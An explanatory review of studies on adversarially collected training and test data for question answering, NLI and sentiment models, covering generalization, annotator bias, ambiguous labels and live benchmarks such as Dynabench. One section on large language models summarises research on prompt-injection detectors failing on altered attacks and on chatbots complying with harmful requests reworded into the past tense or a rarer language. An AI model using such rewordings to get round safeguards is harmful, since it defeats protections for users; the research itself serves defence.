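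The researchers then built three training sets for each target. For example, if three of the five questions about a passage had fooled BERT, they put those three in the "successful" set. They put three of the same five, picked at random, in the "random" set, and three from the group with no model in the "standard" set. The sets therefore had the same number of questions for each passage, which for BERT came to 11,330 training questions per set.

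The table shows exact match scores for RoBERTa, which was not a target, after training on each of the BERT sets. The scores are averages over ten training runs.

| Test | Successful questions | Random adversarial questions | Standard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions that fooled BERT | 49.2 | 48.0 | 42.9 |
| New standard questions | 67.9 | 72.5 | 74.4 |
| *Beat the AI*, against BiDAF | 46.3 | 48.0 | 40.0 |
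| *Beat the AI*, against BERT | 30.2 | 31.3 | 20.0 |
| *Beat the AI*, against RoBERTa | 21.9 | 21.3 | 12.8 |
| Average of 12 other datasets | 38.0 | 42.6 | 43.9 |

The first two rows look a lot like failures moving. Compared with standard training, training on successful questions raised RoBERTa's score by 6.3 points on questions that fooled BERT and lowered it by 6.5 points on standard questions.

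RoBERTa also gained 6.3, 10.2 and 9.1 points on the three test sets from *Beat the AI*. (The paper's text gives slightly smaller figures for two of these.) Different people had written those questions, about different passages, so RoBERTa had learned more than the habits of one group of writers. The gains suggest that the training helps against similar attacks by other people. They don't show how the models would cope with someone looking for their remaining weaknesses, because the questions already existed and nobody attacked the newly trained models.

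The best-known result from the study's adversarial arm applies mostly to RoBERTa. The gains were much smaller for BERT and ELECTRA. On new questions that had fooled BERT, BERT scored 34.4 after training on successful questions and 33.6 after training on standard ones, a difference well within the variation between runs. On the *Beat the AI* questions written against BiDAF, it scored five points lower after training on successful questions than after training on standard ones. ELECTRA, trained on questions that had fooled ELECTRA, showed no clear advantage on the *Beat the AI* sets either.

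### Ordinary questions from elsewhere

The last row of the table covers 12 datasets from a 2019 competition on generalization in question answering. They include biomedical questions, trivia, news and school textbooks. (One of the 12 is NaturalQuestions, which also supplied the study's passages.)

BERT had a higher average score on all 12 datasets after training on the standard questions than after training on the questions that had fooled it, and the difference was statistically significant on nine. Many of the gaps were large. On the biomedical questions, for example, BERT scored 35.1 after training on the standard questions and 23.5 after training on the ones that had fooled it.

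RoBERTa did better when trained on the successful questions on only one of the 12 datasets. This was DROP, itself an adversarial dataset with many numerical questions, where it scored 34.1 instead of 24.4. Kaushik and colleagues sampled 100 questions from each training set and found 11 numerical questions in the successful set, 18 in the random set, and 7 in the standard set. The DROP result fits the pattern, since the adversarial questions helped most on a dataset that resembled them.

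*Beat the AI* found that mixing in ordinary questions removed the loss on SQuAD. Kaushik and colleagues tried the same remedy by adding each set to the 23,100 NaturalQuestions examples. RoBERTa then scored about 73 on held-out questions from that source, whichever set they added. Its average over the 12 datasets tells a different story:

| RoBERTa's training data | Average exact match on 12 datasets |
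|---|---|
| NaturalQuestions alone | 46.6 |
| plus successful questions | 42.2 |
| plus random adversarial questions | 47.0 |
| plus standard questions | 47.7 |

Adding 11,330 questions that had fooled a model made RoBERTa worse on 10 of the 12 datasets. Mixing in other data protected its performance on that kind of data, but not on other kinds. Testing only on the original source would not have revealed the damage.

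### Why did the random questions teach more?

Models trained on the random adversarial questions did nearly as well on the 12 datasets as models trained on the standard questions, and about as well on the adversarial tests as models trained on the questions that had fooled a model. Kaushik and colleagues conclude that trying to fool a model may matter more than succeeding.

The two sets were similar because most of the "random" questions had also fooled BERT. Passages in the training data had an average of 3.3 successful questions out of five, which implies that at least two-thirds of the questions drawn at random from them were successes. So replacing at most a third of the successful questions with failed attempts was enough to raise RoBERTa's average on the 12 datasets from 38.0 to 42.6.

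One likely reason is that the failed attempts restored some common kinds of question that selecting only the successes had removed. In development sets of 1,130 questions each, 148 of the standard questions began with "when", compared with 103 of the random ones and 50 of the successful ones. For "who", the figures were 220, 182 and 159. BERT was probably good at finding dates and names, so writers asked about them less, and discarding the failures then removed many of the date and name questions they did ask. A model trained only on the successes therefore gets less practice with these questions.

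Faulty questions are another likely reason, because they tend to end up among the successes. One successful question was "What is Lothal and its ancient location?", which needs two answers, but the writer can mark only one span. The random set contained simple questions such as "Who created True Detective?"

In ANLI, examples that fooled the target model were much better training data than examples that did not. This doesn't necessarily contradict Kaushik and colleagues' result, because ANLI used test sets made up of model errors and compared the fooling examples only with non-fooling ones, whereas Kaushik and colleagues compared them with a mixture of both.

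Crowdworkers who tried to fool BERT wrote questions that were only slightly harder for it than standard ones. BERT answered 29.6% of a random sample of the adversarial questions exactly right, compared with 32.5% of the standard questions about the same passages and 73.3% of the held-out Google queries. Crowdworkers wrote both sets while looking at a passage, and most of the drop came from this change from search queries.

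### Twenty rounds on ten passages

Wallace and colleagues suspected that adversarial data had looked poor because researchers stopped after too few rounds. A few rounds can uncover a few kinds of error, but many rounds against a model that keeps improving might cover most of what a task requires. Doing this at full scale would take years, so they limited the task to ten paragraphs from out-of-copyright books, on subjects such as sound, yellow fever and the life of Michael Faraday.

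Crowdworkers wrote statements that either followed from a passage or did not. One group had no model to fool, one tried to fool a fixed model, and one tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round. Each group wrote 550 statements per round for 20 rounds. Verifiers checked all of them, leaving about 7,000 per group, or roughly 700 per passage. The training sets included the verified statements that had failed to fool the model.

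The main test was about 1,000 new statements on the same ten passages. Three of the researchers wrote 680, and five other specialists wrote the rest, without a target model. Fifteen crowdworkers labelled each statement, and the researchers dropped 21 statements on which nine or fewer agreed with the intended label. Individual workers labelled the remaining statements correctly 93.2% of the time.

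For the first four rounds, the model trained on standard data performed best. It then levelled off while the others continued to improve. After 20 rounds, the model trained on retrained-target data scored 84.4% and made 26% fewer errors than the standard-data model, whose implied score is about 79%. The model trained on static-target data scored in between, and all three differences were statistically significant.

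The researchers also trained ALBERT on the data to check whether it helped models other than RoBERTa, which had been the target. ALBERT scored 69.1% before training on any of the new data, 83.1% with the standard data, 84.6% with the static-target data and 85.8% with the retrained-target data. The three datasets ranked in the same order as for RoBERTa, but the gap between the best and worst was half as large. Some of the benefit seems to have been specific to the kind of model that writers were attacking.

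The specialists weren't trying to fool a model, so their examples make a better test than a set of examples a model got wrong. The test still isn't a sample of ordinary language, because the researchers wanted challenging examples covering many kinds of inference, and people running the study supplied most of them. Adversarial writers also produced longer and more complicated statements, so their data may have resembled the test more closely than the standard data did.

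### Was the adversarial data more varied?

Wallace and colleagues investigated why the data from the retrained-target group worked best. They cut the three datasets to 6,911 statements each and compared them.

| | No target | Static target | Retrained target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different words | 4,000 | 4,200 | 4,300 |
| Different two-word sequences | 23,300 | 24,800 | 25,600 |
| Similarity to the closest other statement | 41.2 | 41.9 | 39.5 |
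| Average length in words | 10.1 | 10.9 | 12.1 |
| Reading level (US school grade) | 4.9 | 5.4 | 5.9 |
| Accuracy from the hypothesis alone | 75.4% | 69.3% | 69.7% |
| Entailed, among statements sharing over 90% of their words with the passage | 54.2% | 49.2% | 47.3% |

Statements written against the retrained target contained 10% more distinct two-word sequences, but they were also 20% longer, which could account for the increase. The similarity scores, which measure how much wording each statement shares with its nearest neighbour, are more informative. They were lowest for the retrained target and highest for the static one, so writers facing a model that never changed may have been reusing what worked. Sentence structure also became steadily more complex against the retrained target but hardly changed in the other two groups.

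The figures for artifacts need a similar correction, because the datasets had different proportions of the two labels. Always guessing the more common label would be right 58.5% of the time on the standard data and 54.6% on the retrained-target data. The hypothesis-only model beat that baseline by about 17 points on the standard data and 15 on the retrained-target data, so most of the apparent improvement comes from a better balance of labels. For word overlap, the correction makes the improvement larger. Statements that mostly repeated the passage's words were 13 points more likely than average to be entailed in the standard data, but only two points more likely in the retrained-target data. Adversarial writing almost eliminated the word-overlap shortcut but left most of the clues in the hypotheses.

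Wallace and colleagues tested the models on HANS, which McCoy and colleagues built around word overlap, and on the "mismatched" part of MNLI, whose texts come from genres missing from MNLI's training set. Models from all three groups scored about the same as the initial model on both tests, though one might have expected an improvement on HANS.

This is weak evidence against adversarial data, because standard data did not help either. The initial model had already trained on several hundred thousand NLI examples, and 7,000 more based on ten passages were unlikely to change much. Still, the study's gains were limited to the passages it used.

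### Can both studies be right?

The results are easier to reconcile than the headline findings suggest. The number of rounds partly explains the difference, since standard data also led at first in the twenty-round study. But it can't explain all of it, because that study's static target never changed, much like the targets Kaushik and colleagues used, and it still produced better training data than no target in the end. Size alone doesn't explain the difference either, since Kaushik and colleagues' 11,330 questions were more than any group in the twenty-round study contributed. Their questions were spread over 3,412 passages, so each passage had three or four training questions, compared with 700 in the twenty-round study.

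The training sets also differed. Wallace and colleagues kept the attempts that failed to fool the model and had every example checked, which makes their data closer to the random questions in the question answering study than to the successful ones. They also began with a model that had already learned the task from ordinary data. In the question answering study, training on random questions added to ordinary ones worked roughly as well on outside data as training on standard questions, and using only the successful questions gave the worst results.

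The largest difference is in the tests. One study asked whether a model had mastered ten passages, and adversarial data was better for that. The other asked whether a model could answer other people's questions about other texts, and adversarial data was usually worse or no better. On the question they share, whether the benefits reach ordinary data from elsewhere, neither found a clear gain. (The gain on NaturalQuestions that Bartolo and colleagues found came from a study without random assignment.)

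### Would edited examples work better?

Kaushik and colleagues suggested that workers could edit existing questions to fool the model instead of writing new ones, which might keep the data closer to the original mix of questions. Contrast pairs, in which a small edit reverses the label, are a related method that needs no target model.

Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, tested such edits on NLI. They trained RoBERTa on 1,700 SNLI examples plus 6,600 crowdworker edits of those examples. They compared this with training on 8,300 unedited SNLI examples and on the 1,700 originals alone. They ran each kind of training 20 times and tested the models on MNLI.

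The edited data was better than the 1,700 originals but no better than the same number of unedited examples. It was worse than both on a test that adds "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, which introduces a negation without changing the meaning. Huang and colleagues speculate that the edits strengthened the association between negation and contradiction. This could easily have happened, because inserting "not" is often the quickest way to turn an entailed statement into a contradiction.

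Editing also produced less varied data, with 42,500 different four-word sequences in the edited set compared with 60,200 in the unedited set. An edited pair may show precisely where a distinction lies, but the second example repeats most of the first, so a fixed number of examples covers less of the language. Looser edits may be a reasonable compromise. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) reports that freer machine-written rewrites were better than minimal edits for training sentiment classifiers, although the rewrites still had to stay fairly close to the originals.

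### Evidence from large language models

There seems to be no comparable randomized study of human adversarial data for large language models, but several recent experiments test parts of the argument with automated attacks or existing datasets.

Failures still move to attacks that differ from those used in training. *PromptSleuth* (2025) describes a small language model fine-tuned to detect prompt injections, instructions that an attacker hides in text for another model to read. The detector reached an F1 of 0.98 on known attacks but missed 85% of altered versions. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in chatbots. A model trained to resist elaborate, computer-optimised attacks may still comply when someone puts a harmful request in the past tense or translates it into a less common language.

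Hu and colleagues explain this by separating two goals. Adversarial training tries to minimise the model's loss under the worst small change to each training example. What developers want is a low value of

R(θ) = E[ℓ(x, y; θ)]

where ℓ is that worst-case loss for a prompt x and response y, θ stands for the model's parameters, and E is the average over everything people might write. In practice, training averages over a fixed dataset. A better search for the worst change near each example does nothing for requests that are unlike any of the examples. The same applies to human adversaries. Finding many versions of a model's known weaknesses is different from covering the ways in which people use language.

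To remedy this, they had a second model generate varied prompts that would lead to a given harmful response, then trained on 16 of these for each type of harmful behaviour. Hu and colleagues report much better resistance than with earlier methods. One attack in their evaluation generated prompts the same way the training did, so that part of the test shows resistance to the kind of attack used in training, but the other attacks worked differently.

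Training only on hard examples also seems risky for language models. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) used results from thousands of language models to sort the questions in six datasets into ten levels of difficulty. They then fine-tuned seven models on one level at a time. Training helped most on neighbouring levels. The benefit shrank as the gap grew, and sometimes a model did worse than before training. Neither hard nor easy questions alone consistently improved performance across the range. Human measures of difficulty, such as school grade, were mostly poor guides to which questions were hard for the models.

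The effect of example difficulty may depend on the training method. In *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026), a model wrote its own answers and learned from a stronger model's feedback on them. Training on very hard mathematics questions and training on grade-school ones both produced large improvements, with final scores less than two points apart. Covering a range of difficulties still helped the model generalize.

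Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test of training on a language model's own errors in *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on 10,000 SNLI examples. In some versions, they replaced up to 500 examples per label with other SNLI examples that the model had got wrong or was uncertain about. Nobody wrote new examples, so the experiment isolates the effect of selection.

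| GPT-4o-mini | SNLI | Harder outside datasets | Other outside datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 85.0 | 64.8 | 83.0 |
| 10,000 SNLI examples | 92.5 | 59.6 | 79.6 |
| with examples it got wrong | 92.3 | 59.4 | 78.6 |
| with examples it was uncertain about | 92.8 | 61.1 | 80.3 |

Selecting examples the model got wrong did not improve results on outside data. When one of the researchers read 50 of the selected examples, 54% appeared to have the wrong label, compared with 4% of SNLI as a whole. Selecting errors would be expected to produce about this rate, because the fine-tuned model disagrees with SNLI's labels only about 7.5% of the time. If 4% of the labels are wrong and a good model disagrees with nearly all of those, the wrong labels account for just over half of its apparent errors.

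Uncertain examples were a better choice. Only 24% of them appeared to be mislabelled, and they raised the score on the harder datasets by 1.5 points, a gain that was statistically significant when Stacey and colleagues repeated the training 20 times. The harder datasets include ANLI, where GPT-4o-mini scored 58% and 55% on the second and third rounds after training on SNLI alone. RoBERTa had scored only 49% and 44% after training on all of ANLI, so switching to a larger, newer model improved scores on those two rounds more than adversarial training data had improved RoBERTa's.

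Fine-tuning itself had a larger effect than the choice of examples. It lowered GPT-4o-mini's scores on the harder datasets by about five points, and choosing uncertain examples recovered less than a third of that loss. A study of human adversarial data for such models would therefore need to compare the model trained on that data with both the original model and one fine-tuned on standard data.

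## How do the target model and the writers bias the data?

Wrong labels were common among GPT-4o-mini's apparent errors on SNLI, but collecting a model's errors can distort a dataset even if every label is right. The examples still reflect the model that people were trying to fool and the writers' own habits.

### Does a test made of errors measure the task?

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, agree that ordinary tests had become too easy and were full of artifacts, but they think researchers should repair those tests instead of switching to adversarial ones.

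One objection is that adversarial collection can leave gaps in what a test covers. If the target model is good with dates, few questions about dates will fool it, so the finished test will contain few of them. A later model that is bad with dates could still get a high score. Something like this happened to the "when" questions in Kaushik and colleagues' study.

They also object that a test built from one model's errors rewards developers for making models that are "different without being better". Suppose that model A gets 100 of 1,000 ordinary questions wrong, and model B gets 150 wrong, including 40 of the 100 that A missed. On a test made up of A's errors, A scores zero and B scores 60%. B is the worse model, but the test leaves out its other 110 mistakes. Developers could therefore climb a leaderboard without improving their models, for example by avoiding the text that the target model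 was pretrained on.

Kiela and colleagues addressed much the same objections in their Dynabench paper that year. They accept that purely adversarial collection can produce unnatural data, and they recommend combining it with ordinary examples, preferably naturally occurring ones. They also recommend keeping the tests from all earlier rounds and any good fixed test, so that researchers notice if a model loses an old skill. If the data depends too heavily on one target model, researchers can use several different kinds of model as targets together. Kiela and colleagues admit that they can't account for models that don't exist yet, but they assume a group of good models is a reasonable substitute.

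Under this reply, the objection still largely holds for any single adversarial test, because the coverage has to come from the other tests used alongside it. Bowman and Dahl allow for occasional contests that compare how hard it is to find valid errors in several systems. Such contests would avoid the problem with models A and B, because people would attack both.

The main disagreement is over whether ordinary tests can be fixed at a reasonable price. As models improve, the differences between them shrink, so tests need more examples to detect them. Telling 98.0% from 98.1% accuracy takes about a hundred times as many examples as telling 80% from 81%. By Bowman and Dahl's own optimistic estimate, an NLI dataset of 500,000 examples with ten labels each would cost over $1 million. Adversarial tests can be much smaller because they leave out the easy examples.

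### Filtering the same tests with 18 models

In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured how much the choice of model matters. They mainly used adversarial filtering because paying people to write a new test against each of many models would have been expensive. They started with the validation sets of SNLI, MNLI and two multiple-choice tests of common sense, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA.

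For each of 18 language models, one study used AFLite to remove the validation examples whose labels classifiers could most easily predict from that model's internal representations of the text. It then tested separately trained copies of all 18 models on each set of remaining examples.

Filtering with a stronger model generally lowered all models' scores. Most models scored 80–90% on the full MNLI validation set, but none scored above 45% after the researchers filtered it with the strongest model.

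Filtering also changed the models' rankings. On the common-sense tests, stronger models still tended to rank higher, though the exact order depended on which model had done the filtering. On SNLI and MNLI, strong filters scrambled the order badly. This is partly expected, because the models' scores had converged to between 35% and 45%, close enough that a few examples can move a model several places.

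When models were tested on data filtered with the same pretrained model, none rose in the rankings, and all but the weakest fell several places. Chance is a poor explanation, because random changes would have moved some models up. The tested copies were trained separately from the ones used for filtering, so the drop applies to a whole family of models, not just to one copy's quirks like those Bartolo and colleagues found by changing the random seed.

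Phang and colleagues used the five human labels that SNLI and MNLI provide for each validation example to check what kind of examples remained after filtering. The stronger the filtering model, the less people had agreed on the remaining examples. These could be difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled, and the study doesn't establish which. In any case, comparisons between models came to depend on the examples with the least certain labels.

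### Smaller effects in tests that people wrote

These results may not apply to tests made of newly written examples. Phang and colleagues also tested their models, which had trained only on standard data, on ANLI and on AdversarialQA, a set of questions that Bartolo and colleagues collected against three target models.

About half of the models did no better than chance on ANLI's first round, but the stronger ones did clearly better. On the second and third rounds, only the largest versions of DeBERTa, a newer relative of BERT, beat chance. RoBERTa, the target in those rounds, scored well below chance. On AdversarialQA, scores generally fell as the target got stronger, and there were again signs that the target did worse than comparable models.

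The human-written tests were therefore harder for every model and somewhat unfair to the target model, but stronger models still tended to do better on them. This result is less worrying than the scrambled NLI rankings. However, only two of the 18 models had served as targets, and neither was among the strongest models, which had caused the most distortion in the filtering experiments.

### Do models learn the writers' habits?

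A few productive crowdworkers often write most of a dataset. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) tested whether models learn to recognise these workers. They used the standard datasets MNLI, CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA (science questions).

They first gave BERT the writer's ID along with each example. Then they removed five less productive writers from the training data, tested BERT on those writers' examples, and compared its accuracy there with its accuracy on a random split of the same size. They did this for five such groups in each dataset.

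| | MNLI | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | 402,517 | 11,096 | 5,457 |
| Writers | 380 | 132 | 84 |
| Accuracy without writer's ID | 82.9 | 53.6 | 52.2 |
| Accuracy with writer's ID | 84.5 | 55.3 | 56.4 |
| Change in accuracy on unfamiliar writers | −4.6 to +2.5 | −9.5 to +6.5 | −23.3 to −12.4 |

The writers' IDs helped on all three datasets, although the gain on CommonsenseQA could be due to chance. Performance dropped sharply on unfamiliar writers in every OpenBookQA group, but results on the other two datasets were mixed.

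Some writers may write harder questions than others. To check this, Geva and colleagues held out the examples of each of the most productive writers in turn, then moved 10–30% of that person's examples into the training set, keeping its size constant. Accuracy on the person's other examples rose by 10–20 points on CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA, which is hard to explain by difficulty alone. It barely changed on MNLI, perhaps because MNLI is far larger and a few people wrote a smaller share of it.

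Unlike these writers, people trying to fool a model have an extra reason to repeat themselves, because a trick that works once will probably work again. In *DynaSent*, Potts, Wu and colleagues (2020) had crowdworkers write sentences that a sentiment model would misjudge. Many realised that they could attribute an opinion to other people and then deny it, as in "They said it would be great, but they were wrong". Dozens of sentences used this trick, and individual workers also had favourite tricks of their own.

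Williams and colleagues found a less obvious pattern in ANLI's development examples, where the labels were spread unevenly across kinds of inference. Each label accounts for about a third of the examples, but from their figures, only 17–24% of the numerical ones in each round were neutral, compared with 47–54% of those that required outside facts or a judgement of plausibility. This may be because it's easy for writers to make a date right or wrong, whereas a neutral statement has to add something that the text doesn't settle. A number in the hypothesis is therefore a clue that the label isn't neutral. Such clues may partly explain why models can beat chance on ANLI without seeing the context, though the study did not test this.

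### Debatable labels

People can disagree about a label without anyone being careless. Bowman and Dahl illustrate this by asking whether "Ed ate a burrito" entails "Ed ate a sandwich". Most Americans would probably say no, but some regulators have argued that a burrito is a sandwich. A writer who agrees with the regulators can "fool" a model that gives the more common answer.

Disagreements like this account for many of the errors that good models still make. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020) collected 100 new labels for each of 3,113 SNLI and MNLI examples on which only three of the five original labels had agreed. The resulting dataset, ChaosNLI, also covers a third task.

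When Nie and colleagues had 100 more people label each example, the majority label changed for 25% of the SNLI examples and 32% of the MNLI ones. For example, one caption describes a woman on a bench wearing headphones, and the hypothesis is that she is listening to music. Three of the first five people chose entailment, but 93 of the next 100 chose neutral. On another pair, people split 50–50. Models were about 90% accurate on the examples where people agreed most and about 50% accurate on those where they agreed least.

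Verification catches careless mistakes much more reliably than debatable labels. Suppose 60% of people would call a pair neutral and 40% would call it entailment. The model predicts neutral, and the writer claims entailment. If at least two of three randomly chosen verifiers must agree with the writer, the pair has a 35% chance of being accepted with a label that most people would reject. If only 5% of people shared the writer's view, the chance would be below 1%.

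ANLI seems to contain few ambiguous or mislabelled examples. An expert spent several hundred hours labelling the development examples for Williams and colleagues, and judged about 3% of them ambiguous. In one of these, whether a 2012 film is "7 years old this year" depends on when someone reads the example. The expert disagreed with the official label in 3.3% of first-round examples and 2.2% of third-round ones.

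Examples that depended on debatable opinions were three times as common in the third round as in the first, possibly because the third used new kinds of text. These figures rely heavily on one person's judgement. A second expert, who labelled 200 of the examples, agreed with 75% of the detailed tags. ChaosNLI doesn't include ANLI, so its 100 labels per example can't be used to check the tags. The figures also don't cover ANLI's training set, most of which no verifier saw.

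Li and Michael (2022), in *Overconfidence in the Face of Ambiguity with Adversarial Data*, point out that searching for examples on which people and a model disagree may bring in too many ambiguous ones, while discarding examples on which verifiers disagree may leave too few. Either way, a model trained on the data could end up with the wrong level of confidence. For example, it might be right much more or less than 70% of the time when it is 70% confident.

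Li and Michael compared an NLI model trained on standard data (SNLI, MNLI and FEVER) with one trained on ANLI alone and one trained on both. They found no clear difference in accuracy between standard and adversarial training. But the model trained only on ANLI was considerably more overconfident, especially on ambiguous examples, and adding the standard data reduced this overconfidence. ANLI is smaller than the standard datasets and uses different texts, so the overconfidence may not come entirely from the adversarial writing.

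Researchers can deal with disagreement between annotators by keeping all the labels. Potts and colleagues collected five labels for each sentence and found that training on all of them gave slightly better models than training on the majority label. Nie and colleagues recommend testing whether models can predict how annotators divide between labels, which the models of 2020 did badly. Researchers still use ChaosNLI, the dataset Nie and colleagues built, to study how language models handle ambiguous labels, as in *SHALA-LLM* (2026).

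### Which remedies help?

Phang and colleagues suggest filtering with an ensemble of models, but they don't expect this to help with low agreement, which became more common with stronger filters of every kind. If writers have to fool all the models at once, the share of wrong labels could rise, as it does with a stronger target model.

Geva and colleagues recommend that the test set come from different writers than the training set, and ANLI does this for part of its test data. But the training data still contains its writers' habits, and separating the writers doesn't help when many people discover the same trick independently. The MNLI results suggest that it also helps to have many writers and to avoid relying on a few.

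Potts and colleagues tried having workers edit a sentence from a Yelp review. In a small pilot, the edited sentences were longer, more varied in vocabulary, and more like real reviews than sentences written from scratch. The researchers then used only this method and kept the sentences written from scratch out of the test set.

Some of that variety must come from the people who wrote the reviews. The study did not compare models trained on the two kinds of sentence. Huang and colleagues found that edited SNLI examples were less varied than unedited ones, but their dataset had about four edits of each original, while Potts and colleagues used nearly all of their starting sentences only once.

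Editing didn't stop writers from exploiting the rules of the task. The sentiment model could answer only positive, negative or neutral, so many writers mixed praise with complaint in their sentences. Verifiers could choose "mixed", and did so for 18% of this round's training sentences, compared with 4% of those the researchers had taken directly from reviews. Mixed sentences did not count as successes, which helps explain why writers fooled the model only 19% of the time.

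**Checking the examples against people.** Sung and colleagues developed a score, AdvScore, that is high when skilled people can answer a question and skilled models can't. It begins with a standard formula from educational testing:

p = σ(γ(β − θ))

Here p is the probability of a correct answer, β is the skill of the person or model, and θ is the difficulty of the question. The function σ converts any number into a probability, and γ measures how much skill matters for that question. The researchers estimate these values from the answers that people and models give. They then calculate

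AdvScore = μ(1 + κ) / (1 + δ)

where μ is the skilled people's chance of answering correctly minus the skilled models' chance. The bonus κ is larger for questions that separate strong from weak contestants, and the penalty δ is larger when experts' estimated chances of success differ.

The answer to "What is a capital of Georgia?", for example, could be Atlanta or Tbilisi. Skill helps little here, so γ is close to zero, and people and models all have about a 50% chance of answering correctly. The margin μ and the score are therefore also close to zero. The penalty for disagreement has very little effect, because δ is calculated from the same estimated chances, which are nearly identical for a question like this. Across the four datasets that Sung and colleagues scored, δ averaged between 0.01 and 0.11, so it changed the scores by a tenth at most.

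Their own trivia questions scored 0.31 and the 2018 Quizbowl questions scored 0.13. A set of adversarial fact-checking claims scored −0.07, and Bamboogle, a set of two-step general knowledge questions, scored −0.21. Negative scores mean the models did better than the people. The Quizbowl questions had the highest score against 2020 models, but their score fell sharply over the next four years.

AdvScore reduces the dependence on one target because it compares people with a whole group of models, but it requires a lot of human effort. Sung and colleagues collected 1,839 answers from 172 people for their own questions. They also recruited trivia experts to write the questions, because crowdworkers had often produced ambiguous ones in early trials. The score also doesn't measure coverage. A test made up entirely of one kind of trick question could score well if the trick fooled models but not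 people.

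## Can live benchmarks replace fixed test sets?

A fixed test makes models easy to compare until their scores are too high for it to tell them apart. In 2018, the GLUE paper described solving its collection of language tasks as beyond the methods of the time. Kiela and colleagues point out that models saturated GLUE within a year and soon overtook people on its harder successor, SuperGLUE. They built Dynabench as a live benchmark, where people keep writing new examples to fool the latest models.

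### What goes wrong with fixed tests?

A test is saturated when the leading models score so close together that it can't tell them apart. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measured this for 60 language benchmarks with an index:

S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

Here s₁ and s₅ are the best and fifth-best scores, and SE is the standard error of the difference between them. If the top five models tie, S is 1. S was at least 0.7, which the researchers call high, on 29 of the 60 benchmarks.

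That count depends heavily on how they estimate the standard error. They treat a test with n questions as if it had only √n, to stop very large tests from dominating. Suppose the best and fifth-best models score 90% and 88% on 10,000 questions. The index is then 0.82, but it would be practically zero with the usual standard error. When the usual formula was used instead, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band, out of five bands, although their order stayed similar.

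Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated. One likely reason is that developers keep whatever raises their scores on a familiar test, so a whole field can overfit to it even if nobody trains on the answers. Artifacts make this easier, because a model can raise its score by learning them.

Test questions can also leak into training data. Akhtar and colleagues found no sign that keeping a test private prevents saturation, but only four of their benchmarks were private. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) looked for leakage by checking which NLI test items shared eight-token sequences with the training data of two language models. Nearly all the ANLI items did, probably because their contexts came from public texts. But the overlap hardly raised scores on any of the five NLI tests they studied.

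Akhtar and colleagues recommend updating benchmarks regularly and cite Dynabench as a design that resists saturation, but none of their six hypotheses was about how live benchmarks compare with fixed ones.

### How Dynabench works

Facebook AI, now Meta AI, launched the Dynabench platform in 2020. The target models run on the platform's servers, and people write examples in a web browser to try to fool them. The researchers who run a task choose its target models and can recruit volunteers or bring in paid crowdworkers.

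Much as in ANLI, writers see the model's predictions instantly, verifiers check examples, and the next round targets a stronger model. Writers can also open a display that estimates how much each word affected the prediction.

The platform's main score is the verified fooling rate, which Kiela and colleagues call the validated model error rate. They reported these figures for the first four tasks:

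| Task | Verified fooling rate | Examples | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLI | 33.24% | 170,294 | 4 |
| Question answering | 33.74% | 36,406 | 2 |
| Sentiment | 35.00% | 19,975 | 3 |
| Hate speech | 43.90% | 41,255 | 4 |

The NLI rate looks high, because writers had fooled ANLI's target models in only about a tenth of their examples. It seems to cover only the new fourth round. Subtracting the 169,265 examples in the three ANLI rounds from the NLI total leaves 1,029, and 342 errors out of 1,029 gives 33.24%. Similarly, the question answering total exceeds the 36,000 questions from *Beat the AI* by 406, and 137 out of 406 gives 33.74%. If this reading is right, both rates are based on far fewer examples than the table suggests.

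The rise from about 9% in ANLI's third round to 33% in the fourth doesn't mean NLI models got worse, because the fourth round used different passages and two differently designed target models. The writers may also have been more skilled. Kiela and colleagues expected expert linguists to fool models much more often than crowdworkers, and the organizers of an open platform have little control over who takes part.

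Changing the test also makes it harder to compare models over time. Kiela and colleagues reply that researchers already accept this in machine translation, where a contest uses new test data each year and nobody expects scores from 2014 and 2016 to be comparable.

### One score from five measurements

A better remedy is to run the old models on the new examples. *Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) describes a platform of the same name that extends Dynabench to make this possible. Developers upload the model itself instead of its answers, so the platform can test it again whenever someone adds a dataset or metric.

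Dynaboard measures task performance (accuracy or F1), speed, memory use, fairness and robustness. To measure fairness, it replaces names and gendered words with ones associated with another group and counts how often the model's prediction stays the same. To measure robustness, it adds typing errors and similar changes and counts the same thing.

To combine the five, Ma and colleagues borrow the idea of an exchange rate from economics. They rank the models by performance, then compare each model with the next one down. For memory, they divide the difference in gigabytes by the difference in performance and average the results. If the average is 0.5 gigabytes per point of performance, saving one gigabyte is worth two points. A model's Dynascore is

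Dynascore(x) = Σ w(M) × M(x) / rate(M)

where M(x) is the model's result on measure M, rate(M) is the exchange rate, and w(M) is the weight. Performance has a rate of 1. By default it gets half the weight, and the other four measures get an eighth each. Users can change the weights, and the ranking changes with them. Here is what happened on the sentiment task when Ma and colleagues shifted weight towards speed and memory:

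| Model | Performance | Examples per second | Memory (GB) | Default rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 76.1 | 7.5 | 4.8 | 1 | 1 |
| RoBERTa | 73.7 | 9.0 | 4.1 | 2 | 2 |
| T5 | 73.2 | 7.1 | 9.1 | 3 | below 4 |
| ALBERT | 70.6 | 10.2 | 2.0 | 4 | 4 |
| FastText | 53.3 | 32.5 | 1.7 | 7 | 3 |

FastText, a simple classifier based on words and word pairs, rose from last place to third. That ranking could be right for someone who needs a model for a small device and can accept a score of 53%.

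In the default ranking, FastText came below a program that gives every sentence the same label. That program scored only 35.9 for performance, but it got a perfect 100 for both fairness and robustness because changing the input never changes its answer.

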